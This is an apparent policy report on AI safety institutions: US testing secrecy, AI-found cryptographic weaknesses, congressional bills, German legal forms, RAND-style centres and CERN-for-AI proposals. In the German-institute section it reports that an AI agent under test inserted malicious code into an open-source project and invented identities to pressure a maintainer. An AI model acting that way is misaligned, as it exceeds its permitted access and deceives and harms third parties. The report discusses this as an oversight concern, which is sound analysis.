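| The center's reports on models | Details that would help an attacker | Whether the tests were sound and the developer fixed the problems |

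The government would find it hardest to justify withholding the legal basis. An enemy gains nothing from knowing which statute an official relies on, and the government could name it without releasing a lawyer's memo. Withholding the partners' names is easier to justify, because a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest criminals. A congressional committee could review that list in private and report whether the choices looked fair.

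Secrecy also affects allies. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question is particularly relevant to Britain, which lost access for 17 days in September and October.

### Cryptography and the value of security expertise

In December 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before anyone else. Such discoveries are one reason a safety institution might need intelligence officers as well as machine-learning researchers.

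On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The New York Times also reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026).

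The companies announced no pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both also brought forward their own move to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027.

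The NSA was the obvious agency to tell. It employs many mathematicians who specialise in breaking codes, and it knows which weapons, embassies and military networks use a vulnerable method. NIST has its own cryptographers, but the small center that tests AI models could not have judged the danger alone.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American codes and breaks other countries' codes. A weakness that endangers American banks may also help the agency read a foreign government's messages. In the 1970s IBM, working with the agency, designed a national encryption standard to resist a form of attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. But the agency persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. In 2014 NIST withdrew its recommendation of a random-number generator after leaked documents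 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing research. Goldwasser supports disclosing discoveries carefully, but she argues that nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so defenders who stop looking for them may fall behind.

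Suppose that a hostile state has a 3% chance each month of independently finding the same weakness. If replacing the vulnerable systems takes 18 months, the state has a 42% chance of finding the weakness before the work is done. If the replacement takes nine months, the chance falls to 24%. A pause in American research would not change the 3% monthly chance. It would help only if the main danger were a leak from the companies, or if the companies were about to find an attack on systems for which no replacement existed.

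The history of the post-quantum standards supports Goldwasser. NIST chose them through an open competition in which anyone could attack the candidates. In 2022 two academics published an attack on one candidate, SIKE, that took about an hour on an ordinary processor. Because they published it while SIKE was still under consideration, nobody had to replace SIKE across the internet later.

Publishing an attack on a system already in use is more dangerous, though, so the companies had good reason to withhold their methods. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the systems, but it also prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a widely used standard in online finance was safe, but readers still had to rely on people who had seen the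 evidence.

After a briefing from the Americans, Britain's cyber-security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat, The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This was a partial check, since an allied agency isn't fully independent but has different ministers and its own mathematicians. The same method could work for dangerous results in AI safety research. Officials could ask for a publication delay with an end date and explain the reason to scientists with security clearance outside the agency that wants the delay. That would protect the details without letting one intelligence agency decide alone which research should continue.

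### Three proposals before Congress

In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News notes that his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of developers:

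| Proposal | Main difference | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | An advanced model needs approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, developers are liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

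Whether developers need approval before releasing a model matters most when the regulator is short of staff. If a regulator can examine two models a month while developers finish four, 12 models will be unexamined after six months. Under an approval system, those 12 are held back until the regulator examines them. If the regulator only has the power to block models, they are already on sale and nobody in government has examined them. A regulator with $10 million a year would soon face a choice between delaying models and letting them be sold unexamined.

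The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to providing the early warning that Britain's institute lacks, because evaluators inside a company could see how staff use a model before its release. The evaluators might start to identify with the people they work beside, so the government would need to rotate them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole period Gan's model covers.

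These proposals differ more on regulation than on research. Congress has considered research funding in narrower bills, such as Obernolte's, which would give the center $20 million a year, and the plan to give academics computing power. It could pass those bills and leave regulation for later, or create a regulator without funding the research it needs.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

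### Promoting and policing the same technology

All three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The department already runs a National AI Center that connects AI companies with federal buyers (Smith, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*, 2026). A commerce secretary could end up overseeing both a regulator that wants to block a model and another part of the department that is helping to sell it.

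The United States has tried this arrangement before. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the nuclear weapons programme and nuclear research. A 1954 law also made it responsible for encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and for licensing those stations as safe. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted nuclear power, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

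The conflict became public over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if its normal supply fails. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010), by Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, describes small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970 in which the emergency water did not reach the core as the designers had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission issued interim rules and then held long public hearings, where experts from its own laboratories expressed doubts about the rules.

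The division that developed reactors controlled much of the commission's safety research, and its director gave priority to a new type, the breeder. Regulators who needed an answer about existing reactors had to depend on colleagues who wanted to spend the money on other work.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency took over weapons work and developing energy technology. Congress also gave the regulator its own research office, so that it could investigate safety problems without asking those who promoted nuclear power to pay.

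There is still a case for combining the tasks. Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, so two agencies would compete for the same experts. The British worry about losing companies' cooperation also applies here, because developers provide the center with versions of their models that have no safeguards, and they might hesitate to give these to an agency that could only punish them.

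A pure regulator can also become too cautious, because people will blame it for an accident but rarely for a useful product that never appeared. Congress evidently worried about this in 2024, when it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

Separating regulation from promotion does not guarantee independence either. In 1996 Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties. The agency still let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator that depends on a company's engineers can be captured even if it has no duty to promote the company.

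The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because AI companies developed their models largely with private money and need less government promotion than reactor builders did. But the American government still has reasons to want these companies to succeed. The June order lists "global AI dominance" among its aims, and the NSA and the armed forces want to use the models they are helping to assess.

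Testing and technical advice can reasonably stay together, because both depend on the same skills and on companies' trust. The decision to block a model should belong to someone with no responsibility for sales or for winning a race with China. The testers and that decision-maker could use the same laboratory, perhaps a federally funded research centre. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would be only as separate as the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff were after 1961, because one person would still be in charge of both regulation and promotion. If Congress chooses that arrangement, it could at least copy the 1974 act and give the regulator a research budget that officials who promote the industry can't redirect.

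## Legal forms for a publicly funded institute in Germany and the United States

On 8 June 2026 the German government decided to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, but it has not yet chosen the institute's permanent legal form. The institute could become an agency, a company or a foundation, and the choice affects what it can pay, who can give it orders and which secrets it can access. The United States offers another model, in which a government department pays an outside organisation to run a research centre.

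### Germany starts inside two agencies

The National Security Council, which decided in June to set up the institute, is a cabinet committee that the government created in August 2025, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025). The institute therefore began without an act of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute would follow the British model, as DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports.

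Germany's AI safety institute began as a "virtual" body that uses the capacities of two existing agencies, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Office for Information Security covers the security of advanced models, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, covers their safety. The digital and interior ministries set up the institute together, according to *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (Invest in Berlin, 2026).

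Under this arrangement, the two agencies had a working core within about two months of the decision, although Germany had taken two years to act on a promise it made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The formal announcement followed on 31 August.

The institute will have no regulatory powers, but the two agencies that house it do. The Federal Network Agency is Germany's main enforcer of the EU's AI Act. Pralle and colleagues fear that developers will withhold confidential information if the agency could use it to seek action against them. They suggest the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, without details about particular developers.

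Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, has the opposite worry, that the institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing if no authority has to act on a serious finding. A narrow exception would address much of both concerns. The institute could keep developers' information confidential unless it found a grave and specific danger, which the rules could define in advance.

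The institute's scope is also unsettled. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cyber-security, but the digital ministry has since promised a broader second phase, in which the institute would assess the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, proposes in its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the institute focus on cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and leave privacy, employment and AI ethics to others.

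Researchers led by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want to include many of those subjects. One of them, Kevin Baum, argues in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* for a "roof" that connects existing researchers, companies and authorities instead of another separate centre. Either scope is defensible, but adding the assessment of opportunities is riskier because it could gradually turn the institute into a promoter of the technology it tests, a conflict that troubled the US Atomic Energy Commission.

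On 27 October the German government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Outside funding proposals range from €60 million a year to Bitkom's €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The institute is based in Berlin for the first phase only. Saarland wants to host it in the second phase and has offered to pay the rent for a while.

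### The case for a company that the government owns

Bitkom wants the institute to become a GmbH, a German limited liability company, with the federal government as its only shareholder. Pralle and colleagues also consider this promising and give the example of SPRIND, a GmbH through which the government funds high-risk innovation.

The main attraction is control over pay. German budget rules generally prohibit organisations funded mainly by federal grants from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. A 2023 law, the SPRIND Act, lets the company SPRIND decide to exceed that limit when it has compelling reasons, so it can make a candidate a binding offer without waiting for a ministry.

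The same law lets SPRIND manage 30% of its annual federal money itself and carry unspent amounts into later years. Under the same rule, an institute with €75 million a year could keep up to €22.5 million for a computer that arrived late or a model that nobody had expected.

These freedoms come from the SPRIND Act, though, and a GmbH does not get them automatically. SPRIND had already been a GmbH for four years when the Bundestag passed the act. Bitkom therefore proposes that the cabinet quickly found the company and that a law later provide the pay exemption and a route to classified material. But Bitkom also thinks the reputation of the technical director and founding team will decide whether other experts join. Under this plan, the institute would have to recruit the director and founding team before it could pay them more, so the Bundestag should pass the exemption before the company is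 founded or at the same time.

Limited liability can leave outsiders with uncompensated losses. Wählisch recounts that, in July 2026, an AI agent that Britain's institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. If a German test caused serious damage, the GmbH form would in principle protect the federal budget from claims beyond what the company could pay, and the victims would bear the remaining losses. Insurance or a government guarantee could cover those losses.

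By default, a GmbH's shareholders are entitled to its profits, but it can be a non-profit if it adopts charitable articles, which prohibit payouts to shareholders and commit its assets to a charitable purpose such as research. CISPA, a large cyber-security research centre in Saarbrücken, is a charitable GmbH. KIRA, a research group that is itself a small charitable company, recommends a GmbH for a German institute. It registered its lobbying for such an institute in March 2025.

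Charitable status would change little in practice for an institute with one public owner. The institute would have no private investors to pay, and the government could still give its director instructions. The status would matter more if companies bought shares, because it would prevent them from profiting from the institute, though they could still influence it.

AI companies also have an interest in the institute's design. Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global digital companies. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, records that the company is campaigning for a German institute and offering its experience from abroad. A testing institute without regulatory powers suits developers. That does not make the idea wrong, but the government should give less weight to the industry's view on the institute's powers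 than to its view on recruiting engineers.

### Agency, company or foundation

The table compares the GmbH with a federal agency and with a foundation, a legal body that has a fixed purpose and no owners.

| | Federal agency | Federally owned GmbH | Independent foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Public-sector scales, with some allowances | Higher if a law permits it | Its own choice, unless it lives on federal grants |
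| Hiring speed | Usually slowest | Faster, with its own contracts | Faster, with its own contracts |
| Budget freedom | Annual budget, with exceptions | Annual grant, partly transferable if a law permits it | High with an endowment, low with annual grants |
| Ministerial control | Orders, unless a statute rules them out | Government appoints the director and can give instructions | Only through board seats and grants |
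| Parliamentary scrutiny | Questions to the minister, budget and audit | Questions to the government as owner, budget and audit | Weak if it has its own money |
| Access to secrets | Easiest | Possible with clearances and agreed rules | Possible, but ministries may be reluctant |

An agency can be more flexible than it looks. Britain, for example, pays its technical staff an allowance while keeping them in the civil service. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether German public law could provide the same flexibility as a GmbH. The German constitution requires a separate act to create a new, independent federal agency. Passing one would take longer, but a later minister could not abolish the agency without the Bundestag's approval.

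Parliament could also question the government about an institute set up as a majority state-owned company. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled, in a case about the railway company Deutsche Bahn, that the government must answer MPs' questions about companies in which it holds a majority. The public would find it harder to get information, because Germany's freedom of information law applies directly to authorities. A citizen who wanted a GmbH's test results would normally have to ask the ministry responsible for it.

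A foundation's independence depends on how it is funded. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a foundation that advises the government and the Bundestag on foreign policy, relies on annual funding from the chancellor's office, so it is exposed to changes in the federal budget. The Volkswagen Foundation, which supports university research, is not exposed in this way because it has its own capital. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony created it in 1961 with proceeds from the sale of Volkswagen shares.

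### American research centres with outside operators

A US federally funded research and development centre does long-term work that a government department can't do as well with its own staff or ordinary contractors. The department sponsors the centre, and a university, non-profit or company operates it. Their agreement lasts up to five years, and the department can renew it after reviewing whether it still needs the centre. There are about 40 of these centres, and some are more than 70 years old.

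The operator receives information that ordinary contractors do not, including classified files and other companies' trade secrets. In return, it must work in the public interest, disclose its affairs to the sponsor and avoid conflicts of interest. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private companies for other government work. Its employees are not civil servants, so it can pay them more. The government reimburses salaries up to a cap of more than $600,000 a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000.

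The operator need not be a non-profit. A subsidiary of Honeywell, an industrial company, runs Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design nuclear weapons.

RAND, a non-profit in California, operates Project AIR FORCE for the Department of the Air Force. The project began in 1946 as a $10 million contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. Douglas had a conflict of interest because it sold aircraft to the customer it was advising, and RAND became independent in 1948. Project AIR FORCE now receives roughly $50 million a year, about five times what Congress provided for the Commerce Department's AI testing center in 2026.

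RAND still depended on its government sponsors after it became independent of Douglas. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites a history that attributes a decline in RAND's model to federal funding, staff who moved between RAND and government, and weaker ties to universities. The best-known example of the problem is a Vietnam War study that the Pentagon funded outside the Air Force project. Leon Gouré, who led RAND's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, reported that bombing was damaging the enemy's morale. His colleague Konrad Kellen read the interviews and concluded that the enemy would not give up. Critics inside RAND thought Gouré had told the sponsor what it wanted to hear.

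An institute that tests AI models could face similar pressure if its sponsor wanted to use or export them. Having a second team analyse the same results, as Kellen did, would help only if the institute could also publish a disagreement.

A long relationship with a government sponsor does not guarantee continued funding either. MITRE, another non-profit operator, maintains the worldwide catalogue of software vulnerabilities through a centre sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract for this work would expire the next day. The government extended the contract at the last moment, but members of the catalogue's board announced a new foundation because they objected to a global resource depending on one government.

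This form could still suit the American center. Its parent agency, NIST, already sponsors a cybersecurity center that MITRE operates under a 2014 contract worth up to $5 billion over 25 years. A similar center for AI could pay experts well, handle secrets and outlast a change of director at NIST. It would need strict rules about the operator's other income. In 2023 RAND faced criticism for helping to draft President Biden's executive order on AI the same year it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

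### A private institute modelled on RAND

Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, wants to recreate RAND's early intellectual success without its dependence on government. In March 2026 he proposed a research institution with 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. Its scholars would study how companies and states compete, whether safety rules change what developers do, and how countries could verify an agreement. He doesn't want it to test models or work on alignment.

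RAND's strategists developed ideas such as "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, without building any bombs. Wallsten argues that AI governance needs a similar vocabulary and that scholars can develop it without seeing inside a model. The institution would then not depend on developers for access. This approach works for research on incentives, but not for finding out whether a particular model is dangerous.

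He rejects housing such work in universities or government bodies. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, which he attributes to a poor fit with university administration. Government bodies can lose their mission after an election. His claim that the US institute was "dismantled" is overstated, since the renamed center went on testing models.

Frontier developers would provide most or all of a $250 million endowment. They would get no board seats or veto, and they could not take the money back. Trustees would serve staggered terms so that nobody could replace them all at once, and the conflict-of-interest rules would be public.

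The endowment would free the institution from its donors' influence only after they had paid. Wallsten plans to start with a small founding commitment and raise the rest during the first two years, using early research to persuade donors. Meanwhile, the scholars would be assessing companies from which they hoped to receive up to $250 million. A binding pledge before the first appointment would remove that pressure, although companies might be less willing to fund an institution with no track record.

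To pay out $12 million a year forever, a $250 million endowment would have to earn 4.8% a year after inflation. If it earned 4%, the money would run out after about 46 years, and at 3%, after about 33. That is long enough for a small group of scholars, but a testing institute would need a much larger endowment. At the same 4.8% return, paying out Bitkom's €75 million a year would require almost €1.6 billion.

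Wallsten concedes that RAND had great influence without democratic oversight. His proposed institution could have the same problem, because an endowment protects poor work as well as unpopular work. He suggests outside reviews, and thinks the founders should revise or abandon the design if the institution has informed no decision after five years. The trustees would need a written duty to act on such a review, since no funder could force them to.

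He also wants the institution to be far from Washington or Brussels, so that its scholars do not absorb the views of the people they study. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the German institute because its staff will brief ministers at short notice, sometimes on classified subjects. Both recommendations can be right because the two institutions would do different jobs.

### What legal form can protect

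Legal form determines who can give the director orders, which pay rules apply by default and whether owners can take profits. A foundation protects best against ministerial orders. An agency with its own statute is the hardest for a minister to close. None of these forms gives an institute a right to test models, which must come from legislation or an agreement with the developer.

The funding terms determine how well an institute is protected from financial pressure. A GmbH with a protected multi-year budget would have more freedom than a foundation with an annual grant. An endowment gives even more protection, but it makes the institute harder to correct.

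Even an agency can be independent if its head is appointed on the right terms. The Bundestag elects Germany's data protection commissioner for five years, and the government cannot instruct the commissioner or dismiss them over an unwelcome report. An ordinary GmbH could hire engineers more freely than an agency, but its director would be less free to contradict a minister, because the federal government could appoint and instruct the director of a company that it owned.

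Legal form does little to determine whether an institute publishes. The British and American testing bodies are both government offices without a statute, but only the British one still publishes its research. A statute could, however, let an institute publish by default and give security agencies a fixed period, such as 60 days, to object to particular details.

If Germany chooses a GmbH, it will need a law for the pay exemption anyway. The Bundestag could add these protections to the same law, fixing the budget period, the director's term and the right to publish.

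## CERN as a model for a shared AI safety laboratory

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best-known example of countries successfully sharing a research institution. Its members pay according to a formula and leave most scientific decisions to scientists, and the laboratory publishes its results. Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", but their proposals differ, and only some include safety research.

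### CERN's votes and money

Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which limits the laboratory to fundamental research on high-energy particles and closely related work. CERN may not do work for military purposes, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

The members govern CERN through a Council. Each member sends up to two delegates but has only one vote. More important decisions need larger majorities:

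| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | Simple majority of the members voting |
| The budget | Two-thirds of the members voting |
| A new research programme, or the appointment or dismissal of a director-general | Two-thirds of all members |
| Admission of a new member, or a change to the convention | All members |

Contributions depend on national income. In 2026 the 25 members owe CHF 1.23 billion (about $1.5 billion), according to CERN. Germany's share is 20.4%, Britain's is 15.1% and France's is 13.0%. Germany and Estonia have equal votes, although Germany pays 121 times as much.

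On paper, this gives small contributors a great deal of power. The 17 members that pay least supply only 23% of the money, but together they could pass a budget against the other eight. The large contributors have some protection, because the Finance Committee, which advises the Council, could recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) only if the states in favour formed a majority and paid at least 51% of the contributions. According to *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024), the Council also tries to reach consensus and usually succeeds.

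CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. CERN also relies less on any one funder than LawZero might. Its largest funder supplies a fifth of the members' money, whereas Canada and Germany could each supply about 43% of LawZero's. Members can also cover for one another. The CERN Council waived Ukraine's 2026 contribution because of the Russian invasion, and the member states are making up the shortfall in proportion to their shares.

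CERN is a treaty organisation with its own legal personality, so no single minister can close it or rewrite its mission. It has no shareholders. When a research programme ends, the members who paid for it divide any surplus as a refund.

### From proposal to first experiments

In December 1949 the physicist Louis de Broglie called for a shared European research centre in a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne. Kowarski reproduces the message and the agreements that followed in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, passed a resolution in 1950. European states set up an interim council in February 1952, signed the convention in July 1953 and brought it into force in September 1954. CERN's first accelerator started up in August 1957, nearly eight years after de Broglie's message.

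Diplomacy took almost five of those years. An AI laboratory could rent offices and compute instead of building an accelerator, but it would still need an agreement between governments. CERN's founders saved some time by starting work under the interim council. Scientists designed the machines, governments chose the site, and builders broke ground in May 1954, four months before the treaty took effect. Governments could start an AI laboratory the same way, with a temporary agreement and a first budget, while their parliaments considered a treaty.

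CERN still makes its largest decisions slowly. In May 2026, after several years of consultation, the CERN Council asked management to prepare a decision on the next accelerator, and the Council hopes to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Particle physicists can plan that far ahead because the particles they study will not change, but frontier AI developers will probably have released several generations of models by 2028.

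### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The phrase can refer to a laboratory for safety research, a public builder of frontier models or a shared computing facility.

| | Safety laboratory | Public model builder | Shared computing facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | Tests and methods that make AI safer | Models that rival the leading companies' | Computing time for other organisations |
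| What it needs from companies | Access to their models | Chips, staff and perhaps their technical secrets | Chips |
| What its effect on safety depends on | Whether developers use the results | Whether it replaces the race between developers or joins it | Who gets the computing time, and for what |

A government that agrees to a "CERN for AI" without deciding which kind it wants may end up paying for a data centre instead of safety research.

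### The AI Safety Project

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe four possible international institutions. One is a safety laboratory called the AI Safety Project, which they model on CERN and ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. The co-authors include researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Bengio.

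The Project would have its own engineers and a large supply of compute, and would get access to advanced models through agreements with developers. It would recruit leading researchers, including some who would not otherwise work on safety. It need not be a treaty organisation. Ho and colleagues think the British and American governments, frontier developers and non-profit groups would probably start it. They want many more countries to join later so that developers around the world accept its findings.

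A shared laboratory would publish its safety findings for everyone but might let member states jointly own its other inventions or license them cheaply. This would give countries a reason to join instead of waiting for others to pay. It could also pull researchers towards inventions that members can sell.

The proposal has no budget, voting rules or timetable, and Ho and colleagues are unsure whether such a laboratory would be the best way to make AI safer. They worry mainly that developers would refuse the Project access and that it would take safety researchers away from those developers.

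### Plans to build frontier models

In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a much larger institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. The institution would study how models work and how to make them reliable, then use the most promising approaches to build advanced systems. It would also develop applications and hardware.

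Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund universities and companies, as at DARPA, while permanent teams did the most sensitive work inside the institution. A board of member states would have final control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still fitted the mission and one on scaling up and releasing models. The first members would be the European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

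CFG would create the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty. This would avoid negotiating a new treaty like CERN's. The money would come from the EU, member countries and companies, with some income from licensing technology and renting out compute.

The plan would cost €10–12 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN's members pay. If states split €10 billion a year using CERN's scale of contributions, Germany would pay about €2 billion. Yet the whole three-year budget is about what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in one year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. CFG argues that new methods let a poorer competitor catch up, as the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to do around the start of 2025. That is possible, but the plan's reliance on a cheaper method makes it riskier than it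 would seem from its price alone.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and one of Ho's co-authors, would bring the existing developers into one civilian project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a small coalition of companies and countries that would grow as it moved through four steps:

1. Design and build chips and data centres that are extremely difficult to steal from or tamper with.
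2. Speed up safety research, test one another's models, and agree on a plan for building more capable ones.
3. Pool compute, staff and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence, stopping at agreed points to test it.
4. Share the benefits with the world, mostly through controlled access or weaker versions of the models.

The steps would overlap, but Brundage puts security first because without it a country or criminal group could steal whatever the coalition built. He also thinks a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down when it found a safety problem and still stay ahead. Today a developer that pauses may lose its lead in a few months.

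To build trust, one company could contribute 1% of its compute, wait for another company to do the same, and then raise its own share to 3%. Members could also sign promises that take effect only once enough others have signed. For example, five companies might each agree to contribute 10% of their compute if at least four of them took part. None would then risk helping its competitors while getting nothing back.

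Brundage suggests that companies might join to avoid stricter regulation or nationalisation, and countries to gain access to the technology. He admits that the plan lacks detail, for example on how companies would sell what they developed together and how the coalition would treat military uses. The companies would probably also need special permission under competition law.

The plan would give one project a decisive lead, creating the single point of failure that Bengio's several laboratories are meant to avoid. Brundage would address this by spreading power over the centralised technology, for example by asking governments and randomly chosen citizens to approve the most important decisions. CERN does separate control of a machine from its location, but its members would lose little if Switzerland seized the accelerator, whereas a host that seized the world's most capable AI might no longer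 need the other members' consent. The coalition would need a way to lock the host out, and Brundage does not describe one. He also leaves open whether building a rival system would become illegal. Such a ban would make the coalition an authority with exclusive rights.

### What the European Union has funded

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. So far, the EU has put most of its effort into computing.

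The EU already funds 19 "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). The Commission expects about €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors, but only about €1 billion of the total was firm when bidding opened. It wants the sites to be working by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

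European countries have also agreed to create a public-private laboratory for frontier models, the European Future AI Lab. It will start with just over €1 billion, about a thirtieth of CFG's budget, and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its stated purpose is to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers.

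Two smaller schemes support research more directly. In October 2026 the Commission launched pledges for RAISE, through which companies and foundations give scientists access to models, compute, data and training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first contributors. RAISE serves science in general, so safety researchers might benefit, but it isn't specific to them. The European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* describes a separate set of calls, part of which will fund trustworthy AI.

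The EU has therefore begun to fund a shared computing facility and a public model builder, but not the laboratory that Ho and colleagues described. It could support safety research cheaply by reserving some of the new computing capacity for it. If the gigafactories reach their planned minimum size, 5% of their chips would be 35,000, far more than university researchers can normally use. Reserving chips would not, however, give anyone access to a company's model.

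### One machine or many models

Physicists share CERN because they need an accelerator that few countries can afford alone, and a partly built one produces no collisions. Even the United States gave up on its Superconducting Super Collider, which the House of Representatives voted to stop funding in 1992. Frazier notes that several European countries closed their own particle-physics laboratories to concentrate their money and staff at CERN.

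AI safety research doesn't depend on one machine in the same way. Many projects need only a few chips and a freely available model. Others need frontier models, which companies have already built. For these projects, the laboratory needs permission to use the models more than construction money, and a treaty among governments that own no frontier models would not provide that permission.

Experiments vary in how much access to a model they need. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop many tests through an API, which lets them send questions to a model and receive its answers. Researchers who want to study a model's internal workings need its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but an older model may be good enough. A shared laboratory could start with API access and the weights of older models, which developers have less reason to withhold.

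Some results from older models would not carry over to newer ones. For example, only newer models might be capable enough to recognise safety tests. To study this, the laboratory would need either the newest models' weights, which are the most valuable to a thief, or a comparable model of its own. Building that model would cost billions and turn the laboratory into another frontier developer.

AI equipment also has a shorter useful life. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and still supplies particles to larger machines, but AI chips usually lose their advantage within a few years. A steady income would therefore be more useful to an AI laboratory than one large construction grant.

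### Secrecy and military work

CERN's duty to publish builds trust because each member can see that its rivals are not getting secret results. A safety laboratory could publish a method for understanding what a model is doing, but immediately publishing a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards would help criminals.

Sharing such a result only among members would still be risky. In a laboratory with as many member states as CERN, 25 governments might expect to see it. If each had a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership and dividing sensitive information between teams. Both measures would reduce leaks but also make it harder for members and outside scientists to check the work.

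CERN's ban on military work would be hard to copy for similar reasons. Few discoveries at CERN have an obvious use in war, but an AI safety laboratory that tested whether models could help people develop biological weapons might need classified knowledge, which governments are unlikely to share with an international staff.

A narrower mandate would avoid much of this difficulty. The shared laboratory could study alignment, oversight and the inner workings of models, and publish its results by default. National institutes such as Britain's could keep running the tests that require secret information. Some alignment research would still turn out to be dangerous, so the laboratory would need a way to delay publication, but it would not need a weapons programme's security system.

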